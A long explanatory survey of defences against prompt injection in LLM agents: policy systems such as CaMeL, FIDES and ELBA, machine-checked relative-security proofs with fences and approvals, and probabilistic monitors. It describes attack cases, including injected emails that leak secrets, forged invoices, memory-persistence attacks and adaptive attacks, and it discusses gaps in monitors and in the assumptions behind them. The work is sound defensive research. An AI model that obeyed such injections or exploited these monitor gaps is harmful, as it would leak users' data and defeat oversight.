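Exceptions are unavoidable in practice. For example, a clinic has to send appointment confirmations even though they reveal that somebody is a patient. Information-flow researchers call the deliberate release of secret information "declassification". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) says the purpose of declassification is to make the exceptions explicit and auditable. An auditor could then read the clinic's list of exceptions instead of guessing what the agent might reveal.

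### The cost in completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, calls the loss of completed tasks comparatively modest.

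Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the policy and the kind of work.

The FIDES evaluation shows where the tasks go. Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent without checks, the same agent with policy checks, and FIDES with policy checks, all using GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

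| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either agent once the checks were on. The checks alone stopped the attacks, and FIDES completes more tasks under the same rules. Its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16 with o1, a stronger model. With GPT-4o, the loss in task completion compared with unprotected systems was 34 points, although Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest.

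Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy should prevent if a stranger could have written the file. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names or calling tools it didn't need, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

AgentDojo's automatic check still counted three successful injections against FIDES with its policies on. The figure of zero comes from a manual review, in which Costa and colleagues dismissed some of the apparent successes in their tests because the policy had blocked the tool call, some because the policy permitted the action, and some because the attack changed only text. These are reasonable grounds, but the zero therefore applies to the chosen policy, not to every harm that AgentDojo recognises. The team also used AgentDojo's attacks to label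 the data, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A clinic would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear.

### Policies as types

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces policies with an ordinary programming language. In its system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, which gives every value a type, such as number or text. A type checker rejects a program that uses a value where its type doesn't fit. Types can also restrict what a program may do, for example by preventing it from accessing files.

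For the clinic, a programmer could define a type called RegisteredAddress and make the patient register the only source of such values. The tool that sends records would accept only addresses of that type. If the agent wrote a program that passed an address from an email to that tool, the type checker would reject the program before it ran. Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea on bibliographies, where the agent could write only entries from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

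They prove that any property the language enforces for all programs that pass the type checker also holds when agents write some of the code. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that gets a program from a model, checks its type and runs it. The result is a normal program in the same language, so the language's existing guarantees apply to it. An agent's program may call further agents, so the proof starts with agents that can't call any others and works up. It treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the model behaving well, though it does depend on the compiler, the libraries and the programmer's choice of types.

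Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read untrusted data and then use tools. The agent starts a second agent to read the data, and the second agent loses privileges according to what it has read. ELBA handles secrecy and integrity labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library that has its own published proofs and does some of its checking at runtime.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With policies on and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Both systems lost a large share of the tasks when policies were on, even with models much newer than GPT-4o. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL. It also enforces a new kind of policy that the team designed for it, so some of its advantage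 may come from the policy rather than the system's design.

AgentDojo's attacks could not tell the systems apart on security. All four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack, even with policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever an agent read data containing an injection, their software replaced the agent's task with the attacker's instructions, so nobody had to find words that would fool the model. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model:

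| ELBA in the simulated worst case | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded | 16% to 42% | 0% |
| User tasks completed | 67% to 76% | 40% to 48% |

Zhou and colleagues give confidence intervals for every figure in this test except the failure rate of zero. They argue that policy enforcement is deterministic and so "not a statistical quantity". If we treated the 735 clean runs for one model as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.41%. If the seven repeats of each combination always agreed, there would be only 105 independent trials, and the bound would be 2.8%. Both bounds are far weaker than a theorem that covers every possible program.

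However, the theorem is about a mathematical description of ELBA, while the runs tested the software. The theorem could hold even if there were a mistake in the policy or in the code that connects Haskell to AgentDojo. The 735 clean runs are some evidence that there is no such mistake, but they do not prove it. The count of zero violations also depended on human judgement, because AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks, and the team reviewed them and decided that none was a violation.

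### Adaptive attacks on a fixed policy

Nasr and colleagues did not try their adaptive attacks on designs like CaMeL. Attacking such a design differs from evading a filter because the attacker has to do harm with actions that the policy allows, or find a part of the system that the policy doesn't cover. The worst-case test of ELBA gave the attacker full control of the agents that read injected text, but it used only AgentDojo's five malicious goals for Slack, whereas a real attacker would look for a goal that the policy permits.

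Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company's laboratory, argue that nobody has given this class of defence the systematic adaptive testing that filters and trained models received. They have begun such testing in a preliminary study that has not been peer reviewed, but they tested Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES. Progent is a monitor that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can update them during a task, and the adaptive attack targeted that model.

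The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. Averaged over three AgentDojo environments, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. No attack worked in the office environment, even without a defence. Averaged over the other two environments, the three success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

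Surprisingly, the adaptive attack appeared weaker than the original. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the changes meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the instructions less forceful for the agent. They did not run the adaptive attack against an unprotected agent as a positive control, and they acknowledge that the result is inconclusive.

Other evidence from adaptive attacks is just as thin. Li and colleagues report that a small adaptive search against PACE failed on all 30 targets, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the attack success rate if the targets count as independent trials. They also note that their theorems cover a different version of PACE from the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that one of its two checks blocked, so the full guarantee does not apply to it.

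A design can also lose its protection when someone adapts it. *INFUSE* (2026) describes an attempt to bring CaMeL's central idea to agents that run commands in a computer's shell. Rebuilding all of CaMeL was out of scope, so the researchers added a fixed check on commands, with a policy derived only from the user's request. The check left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. They say this result applies to their adaptation and not to every version of CaMeL, but a buyer who reads "CaMeL-style" in a product description has reason to ask which parts of CaMeL the vendor kept.

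### Objections and replies

Many critics worry most about the policy. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that asking end users to do this makes him deeply nervous. Labels can also be wrong. If the receptionist pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system treats that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to assign the first labels. They also say that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label.

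Defenders can reply that people can at least inspect a policy. The clinic can read a one-page policy, have a specialist review it and correct a mistake once, whereas no one can read a model's weights to find out which emails will fool it. Vendors could also supply careful defaults, as Willison hopes. This reply is convincing for a clinic with three tools but weaker for an assistant with hundreds, because its policy may be too long for anyone to check.

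Policies on actions also do not prevent false text. If an email contains an instruction to leave out a patient's allergy, the quarantined model may write a summary without it, and the dentist will read that summary without any tool call having broken a rule. CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals. *AttriGuard* (2026), which compares another defence with CaMeL and others, removed 62 of 944 attack cases because they changed only text or because the user had told the agent to follow untrusted content. FIDES could require every argument of a tool call to be trusted, but then it could no longer send anyone a summary of an outside email.

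When a system asks for approval whenever it is unsure, people stop reading the questions. Suppose the clinic's policy clears 95% of its thousand daily messages and one message in 10,000 is an attack that triggers a question. The receptionist will answer about 500 questions for each real attack. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kolluri and colleagues, reply that fixed policies can reduce the number of questions. Agents that now ask about every risky action could stop asking about those that the policy shows to be safe. But this doesn't help with the remaining questions, which are the ones an attacker will try to trigger.

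The last objection is that many useful tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted data. In the FIDES classification, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks require steps that depend on what the agent reads. Most of the clinic's work is like this, since the assistant has to read a message to know what the patient wants. Some designers accept this limit in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

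FIDES and ELBA recover part of what this gives up. The clinic could have a quarantined model sort messages into a few categories, such as booking, cancellation or opening hours, and let the agent follow a fixed procedure for each. An attacker could still choose the category but could not invent a new procedure. The difficulty remains when the user wants a stranger's text to decide a consequential action, as in "pay the invoice in this email". The real supplier's invoice and a forged one both arrive by email and carry the same label, so the policy has to block both, require the user's approval, or limit payments, for example to £200 and only to suppliers the clinic has paid before.

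## PlanTERS: a machine-checked proof for agents

CaMeL and FIDES both need someone to write a policy, and CaMeL's designers argued that its design makes it secure but did not prove it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, takes the policy from the user's task and gives machine-checked proofs. The PlanTERS framework is a mathematical model of agents and monitors, not software that a clinic could install. It shows what a full proof about agents looks like and how many conditions such a proof needs.

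### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and skip the routine steps. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, the author writes every definition, theorem and proof in a formal language. The program accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of the program's logic. The checking code can be small, and *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes a checker with fewer than 2,700 lines.

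The survey gives two reasons to doubt a checked theorem. The proof might break the rules of logic, which a computer can check, or the theorem might not mean what people think it means, which only a human reader can judge. For example, suppose an agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing in any run that finishes. An assistant that answers email in an endless loop never finishes a run, so it meets this definition even if it sends every record to an attacker. Isabelle would accept a proof that this assistant is secure, because the theorem is true under that definition. Dongol points out this problem and judges looping agents on infinite runs instead.

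Machine checking also makes it matter less who wrote a proof. Dongol generated the Isabelle theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and Isabelle checked every proof. Isabelle would have caught a gap in the AI's reasoning but not a badly chosen definition, so Dongol compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version. A reader should also check that no proof is missing. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents machine-checked theorems about agents' memory, notes that Lean only gives a warning when an author omits a proof.

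### Why noninterference rejects a calendar assistant

Alice has an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with her free times, whoever sends them. If an attacker sent the same request in two possible weeks that differed only in whether Alice was free on Tuesday, the replies would differ. Noninterference requires the replies to be the same, so the assistant violates it by doing what Alice wanted. Declassification would allow an exception for the calendar, but somebody would have to write such exceptions for every task.

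Obeying an injected instruction does not always make an agent insecure, because the attacker may gain nothing from it. Suppose the attacker's email tells the assistant to send Alice's calendar instead of requesting a meeting. If the assistant obeys, the attacker learns Alice's free times, which he could also have learned by asking for a meeting. But if the assistant also holds a reset code from another task and obeys an instruction to include it, the attacker learns something that no honest email would have revealed.

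### Relative security

Dongol's criterion compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, a list of steps that a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model treats untrusted content as data and never follows instructions in it.

Let Act(r) be the untrusted content that the agent reads in run r, and let Obs(r) be what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ form a leak if

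> Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

A leak occurs when the attacker does the same thing in two runs with different secrets and sees different results, which tells him something about the secrets. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between two sets of secrets, the reference agent also has one between the same two sets. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones.

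The attacker has to send the same content in both reference runs, but that content can differ from what he sent the real agent. The criterion therefore accepts the calendar injection, because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same free times. It rejects the reset code injection because no email makes the reference agent reveal the code.

The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) develops machine-checked methods for showing that this guessing leaks no information that ordinary execution wouldn't also leak.

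Because the reference agent may receive different content, relative security can allow large leaks. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit code once and replies "right" or "wrong". An honest guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole code instead, relative security still holds, because for any two codes there is a guess that would get different replies. Dongol uses a similar example to motivate uniform relative security, a stricter version in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets. The injection violates this stricter version.

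In return, relative security makes an agent easier to review. If the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, a relatively secure agent reveals no more than that, even under attack. A reviewer can therefore work out what the plan discloses without considering injections.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted content. For example, Alice's assistant might look up her account number and then summarise an email for her. An injection in the email could make the model put the account number into a web request to the attacker's server. The plan never uses the web, so the monitor can withdraw the web tool when the assistant reads the email without affecting the summary.

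Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under four conditions:

- the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read;
- the agent never gets those tools back;
- each injection causes a single tool call;
- the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

The theorem covers runs that finish, against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It extends to endless runs if the model cannot keep obeying injections forever. Within these limits, the attacker decides which text the model treats as an instruction, when the model obeys, and which secrets it puts into the call, so the proof doesn't assume that the model can resist even one injection.

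Comparing the real agent with the reference agent, run side by side with the same secrets and the same emails, shows why the theorem holds. Before the first untrusted read, the real model has no injection to obey, so both agents take the same steps. When they read the email, both monitors withdraw the tools. If the real model then obeys an injection, its monitor refuses the call and the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits. The real agent then continues with its plan, and both agents again take the same steps.

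Throughout, both monitors are in the same state, and once the real model has read untrusted content, its monitor blocks every call that an injection can make. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both agents, and any leak by the real agent is also a leak by the reference agent. This argument also proves uniform relative security, because the reference agent reads the same emails as the real one.

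The position of the fence matters. Dongol compares three plans that contain a "lock" step, which withdraws the tool for sending messages:

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, read the email | Nothing |

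Middle Fence can leak data even though the agent reads the secret only after the lock. The agent's memory may hold data from an earlier session, and an injection can send that data before the lock takes effect. In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. In an agent, the fence has to come first, because an injection adds its own leaking call, which can come at any time after the read.

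An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools restored. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's input, an injection in that email can make the model use them. Dongol solves this by restoring tools only when the harness starts a new session with an empty input.

The theorem covers only injections that consist of a single call. PlanTERS treats the model's planned work, such as writing a summary, as a fixed calculation that injections don't corrupt, so the theorem doesn't cover an email that makes the model include a diagnosis in a reply the plan was already going to send. Dongol models corrupted answers separately, and they leak data unless labels stop them. An injected program with several steps can also bypass a fence by overwriting a variable that the plan later sends. Discarding the program's changes when it ends prevents this,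 as long as the fence also blocks the program's reads.

### Two kinds of approval

A fence on the sending tool would stop the calendar assistant from replying to anyone. Asking Alice for approval lets the assistant reply after reading an email, but the details of the approval matter.

In the first design, Tool Approval, Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows one message. The model may follow an injected instruction after she approves but before the plan sends her reply. The injected message then sends her private data to the attacker and uses up the approval, so Alice's reply never goes out.

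In Call Approval, the monitor allows only the exact reply that Alice approved. Suppose she approves the reply "Tuesday", and an injection tells the model to send the day of her operation, which is in the assistant's memory. If the operation is on Thursday, the monitor blocks the injected message and the planned reply goes out on time. If the operation is on Tuesday, the injected message is identical to the approved one, so the monitor lets it through one step early and blocks the planned copy.

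Either way, the attacker receives one message that reads "Tuesday". If he sees only the contents and order of messages, he learns nothing about the operation. Dongol proves this for every injection that tries to send something, provided the model doesn't obey forever. But the design is insecure if the attacker can also measure when the message arrives, because the timing reveals whether the operation is on Tuesday.

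Even the definition for the attacker without a clock can miss a leak. It compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages between consecutive reads. If a secret determines whether he receives one message or two, the two runs are never compared. This is less of a problem for the fence theorem, because its proof matches every run of the real agent with a reference run that sends the same messages. Any difference in the number of messages must then come from the plan.

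Refusals can also leak secrets. In another example, a secret setting controls whether the agent may use an internal tool. An attacker who sees an error message about that tool learns the setting, even though the plan never reveals it.

### Twenty-five agents and seven assumptions

The Isabelle development has about 31,600 lines in 89 files. It includes verdicts on 25 small agents, which Dongol calls litmus tests. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the other six are secure only under further conditions, for example that the attacker can't see refusals.

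Many of the secure verdicts cover less than the word "secure" suggests. For eight of the ten agents, the verdict covers only the attacks written into the example, although the fence theorems extend two of these verdicts to wider classes of attack. The calendar assistant, for example, is secure only against an instruction to send the calendar. That verdict holds for every possible calendar, but it is otherwise closer to a test of one attack than to a general guarantee.

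All the theorems also assume that the harness works in a certain way. Dongol lists seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | The model chooses the next step itself |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
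| Mediated reads | Content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The harness loads an email before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The attacker receives an error message |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Showing Alice a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
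| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A saved memory carries an instruction into the next session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts | A calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

These failures are realistic. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, an injection saved an instruction in long-term memory, which ChatGPT loaded into later conversations. This broke the assumption that each session starts fresh. Dongol models the attack and proves that a fence works again if the monitor treats the saved memory as untrusted content.

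### What the theorem leaves out

PlanTERS does not cover multi-agent systems, so a proof about the clinic's email assistant would not apply to the notes the assistant sends to the scheduling agent. It also excludes side channels, probabilistic guarantees and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It does not cover planner errors either. If the planner mistakenly writes a plan that sends records to anyone who asks, the reference agent sends them too, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

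The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan fixed in advance and therefore no reference agent to compare them with. The clinic's assistant works this way, like most ordinary agents, so the clinic would have to rebuild it around fixed procedures before the theorem could apply.

The fixed-schedule condition rules out a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey an injection. Real models may do this, since an injection can contain a conditional instruction. A fence would probably still help, because it blocks the calls whenever they occur, but Dongol leaves this case to future work.

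The largest exclusion is hijacking that leaks no secret. In one of AgentDojo's banking attacks, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The extra payment reveals no secret, so relative security accepts it. A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), introduces relative integrity to cover such cases. It requires that any sequence of actions an attacker can cause is one the reference agent could also produce, given the same trusted inputs. The reference agent pays only once, so the second payment violates relative integrity.

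Dongol extends the fence theorem to this property, but a fence that blocks the attacker's payment also blocks payment of the honest bill. Limiting payments to known payees is less restrictive, though an injection could still make the agent pay one of them twice. Relative integrity also allows an injection that only changes the payee on an invoice, because the reference agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had originally named the attacker. Whoever designs the plan therefore still has to deal with the forged invoices that caused trouble for CaMeL and FIDES.

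Some attacks are possible even when relative security and relative integrity both hold. Suppose a support desk uses a model to check whether an email contains the right customer credential, and an attacker finds a message that the model always accepts. The attacker can then use that message to get any customer's order details. Both properties still hold, because an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply, and the reference agent already lets strangers test guesses. Dongol adds a third property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The support desk does not satisfy it.

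In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts, a single 18-character input exploited this weakness to get past 43 defences that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these 43 cases, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. Comparing the credential in ordinary code, instead of asking the model to do it, fixes the problem. The computer had correctly checked the earlier properties, but a person had to notice that they allowed this attack.

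### From the model to the running code

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and becomes equally useless, so comparing the two agents doesn't reveal the loss. Dongol says task completion needs a separate check. A buyer should therefore want a measured completion rate alongside the proof, like the rates published for CaMeL and FIDES.

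Removing a permission can change a verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan includes emailing a secret to the attacker, and an injection leaks the same secret through the web tool. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor withdraws the email tool, only the injected leak remains, and the agent is no longer relatively secure. Relative verdicts on two agents therefore can't establish which one reveals less.

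As with ELBA, the proof is about a mathematical description, and someone has to show that the running software matches it. *Proof Driven Development* (2015) describes how mismatches usually arise. Engineers prove things about a model, then use it only as a guide when they write the program. Its example is Heartbleed, a serious bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, where the implementation was unsound even though the underlying cryptography had proofs.

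The bugs found in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, show where to look for mistakes. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that all of them were in the specifications and the unverified code, mostly in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions. A trusted computing base is everything that a proof relies on but doesn't cover, and *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls it "the main threat to validity" of a verification result. For an agent with a fence, the trusted computing base includes the harness and the list of tools that an injection might call. If the developer adds a tool and forgets to put it on the list, the theorem no longer applies.

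Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap. Garby and colleagues used Lean, the language of their proof, to write the code that calls the model. An earlier Lean project verified only a description of a workflow and ran the agent outside Lean. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean and prove properties of them, for example that an agent has no network access after reading a sensitive file. Their system then enforces the policies on what the agent's commands actually do, including network calls made inside a script. Dongol's follow-up paper verifies real C code, but only for programs that run partly inside a protected area of a processor, and its results about agents still concern formal models.

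Testers can also use Dongol's proofs that an agent leaks, because each contains a concrete test: two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that distinguishes the secrets. The clinic could set up two copies of its system with different patient records, send both the same hostile email and compare everything the two copies send out. It would need to fix the language model's random choices or repeat the test many times. If the outputs differ by more than the plan would disclose, the system leaks, and either an assumption is false or the theorem never applied to it. If they don't, the clinic has some evidence that its software matches the formal model, but only for the cases it tried.

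## Proofs that carry probabilities

Software can check the clinic's rule about registered addresses with certainty, because it only has to compare two addresses. A rule such as "never send confidential files outside the company" also requires deciding which files are confidential. Usually a classifier does this, a program that sorts text into categories and is sometimes wrong. If the classifier labels a confidential file as harmless, the monitor can apply the rule perfectly and still let the file out. A proof about such a monitor has to include the classifier's error rate, so it proves a limit on the probability of a leak.

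### Two checks that miss the same message

Suppose the clinic puts two checks between its assistant and the send tool. One looks for names and dates of birth, and the other asks a language model whether the message reveals anything medical. Either can stop a message, so a leak happens only if both miss it. In separate tests on messages they should have stopped, the first missed 2% and the second 3%. Multiplying the two rates gives a leak rate of 0.06%, or six in every 10,000 such messages.

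The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, and testing each check separately can't show that. Suppose 2% of the messages are in Polish, and both checks were trained on English text. The first check misses exactly the Polish messages, and the second misses those plus another 1% of all messages. The miss rates are still 2% and 3%, but the leak rate is 2%, about 33 times the 0.06% that multiplication gives.

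It can't be higher than 2%, because every message that gets past both checks gets past the first:

> P(both miss) ≤ min(P(first misses), P(second misses)).

This bound is sound, meaning that it is certain to hold if its only premises, the two miss rates, are correct. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered safeguards, includes both this bound and the product, and calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Layers that share training data or a base model tend to fail together. Adding a third and fourth check trained on English would leave the clinic's leak rate at 2%.

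Knight and Leveson found shared failures in programs that people had written, and language models have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Using another company's model for the second check may not help much either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on checks for agents' actions, cites a finding that when models from different vendors are both wrong about a case, they agree most of the time.

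The clinic could run both checks on the same messages and count the joint misses. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is at most 2% takes 149 messages without a joint miss. Showing that it is at most 0.06% takes 4,992, but checks with a true joint rate of 0.06% would produce about three joint misses, on average, in that many messages. Overlap between failures is also harder to measure when a check rarely misses. In one test in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a safeguard stopped 96% of the attacked prompts, which left too few misses to show whether it failed together with the others.

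### Uncertain facts in a policy

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) builds this worst-case reasoning into a monitor. The monitor's policies are in Datalog, a simple logic language consisting of facts and rules for deriving new facts. Each starting fact has a range of probabilities, such as "this file is sensitive, with probability between 10% and 20%", instead of being simply true or false as in ordinary Datalog.

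In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B, copies the joined file and sends it to an outside supplier. A classifier gives A a 90% probability of being sensitive and B a 20% probability, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The policy has three rules:

- the redacted version of A is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed;
- the joined file is sensitive if either part is;
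- a copy is sensitive if the original is.

The first rule requires two events with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the probability that both happen is at most 10%. The joined file is then sensitive with probability at most 10% + 20% = 30%, reaching 30% if the two parts are never sensitive at the same time. If we assume independence, the probability is 9% for the first part and 27.2% for the joined file. If the company blocks anything with a leak probability of 30% or more, a monitor that uses the independence estimate will send this file, while one that uses the worst-case bound will block it.

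The difference can be much larger. If the agent redacts the same file twice and each pass has a 10% failure rate, assuming independence gives a combined failure rate of 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

A simpler monitor would turn each probability into a yes or no before applying the policy, which loses information. Suppose a classifier gives two messages a 45% and a 25% probability of mentioning a confidential client. With a cut-off of 50%, both count as harmless. Yet the probability that at least one of them mentions the client is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

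To find the exact worst case, a computer can list every combination of true and false facts, then find the probabilities for those combinations that make a leak most likely while satisfying the rules and staying within the known ranges. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but it grows too fast with the number of facts to be useful during a run. The six facts in the example have 64 combinations, and 40 facts would have about a trillion.

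The monitor therefore solves an easier problem, a semidefinite program that tracks only the probability of each fact and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. Pairs are enough to express the policy because a rule with many conditions can be split into steps with two conditions each. The problem's size now grows roughly with the square of the number of facts.

Simplifying the problem doesn't make the bound unsafe. Every real probability distribution that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the easier ones, so the easier problem searches a larger set, and its maximum can't be lower:

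> true risk ≤ exact worst case ≤ computed bound.

The monitor may block an action that the exact calculation would have allowed, but never the reverse. (The theorem is about the exact solution of the easier problem. Numerical software finds that solution only approximately, so a careful operator would leave a small margin.)

The proof still depends on the starting probabilities being right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on labelled examples and using the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. If a policy relies on ten tools and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. Using a 99.5% bound for each tool would keep that chance to at most 5%.

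### How well the fast bound works

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on 197 sequences of computer commands and 377 runs from ATBench, a collection of agent runs for testing safety. They generated the classifiers' probabilities and the redaction tool's failure rates at random, and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation. An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a limit of 20%, 50% or 80%. The results therefore measure how closely the fast calculation matches the exact one, not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

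The monitor caught every violation, as the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not rule out excessive blocking, but only 1.7% of the monitor's blocks were unnecessary at one limit on ATBench, and none were in the other five tests. The paper calls the share of justified blocks "utility", which is a different measure from the share of tasks completed reported in the evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES.

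A simulation that assumed independence caught 60% to 70% of the violations in the command sequences. But it also drew each probability at random from its range, while the worst case uses the top of the range. When the researchers used the top values instead, the simulation caught 83% to 96%, depending on the limit. The independence assumption therefore explains fewer of the missed violations than the first comparison suggests.

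Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the joined file has a 36% chance under independence, but only 20% if the two are always sensitive together. When the researchers declared all the input files in a simulation positively correlated and set the limit at 20%, only 61% of the blocks were justified if the monitor assumed independence, compared with 98% if it took the known correlations into account.

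The calculation took 0.22 seconds on average for the command sequences and 0.30 seconds for ATBench. Praline, an earlier system that also allows for correlated facts, took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. Six other tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, were more complicated, and Praline was faster on them, taking 0.33 seconds compared with 1.9.

Long runs are a more serious problem because small risks add up. If an agent joins 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the risks are independent. The monitor must then block the action or ask the user. Someone also has to specify how each command passes on sensitive data, which is manageable for a copy command but not for scripts the agent writes itself.

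### Harmful answers to one prompt

Like classifiers, the model itself is a source of chance, because its output varies from run to run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

If only one answer in a million is harmful, a few hundred samples will almost certainly contain none, and the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval will be zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 in ten million, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 7 in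 ten million, and further searching can only raise this lower bound.

The method decides where to search first by comparing the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It starts with branches that are fairly probable and have activations like those for the harmful answers. Poor guidance would slow the search but couldn't make the bound wrong, because the bound counts only harmful text that the search has found.

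The search needs the model's next-token probabilities and activations, which are available to the developer or, if the weights are public, to anyone. Sampling needs less access, since a tester only has to send prompts and read answers.

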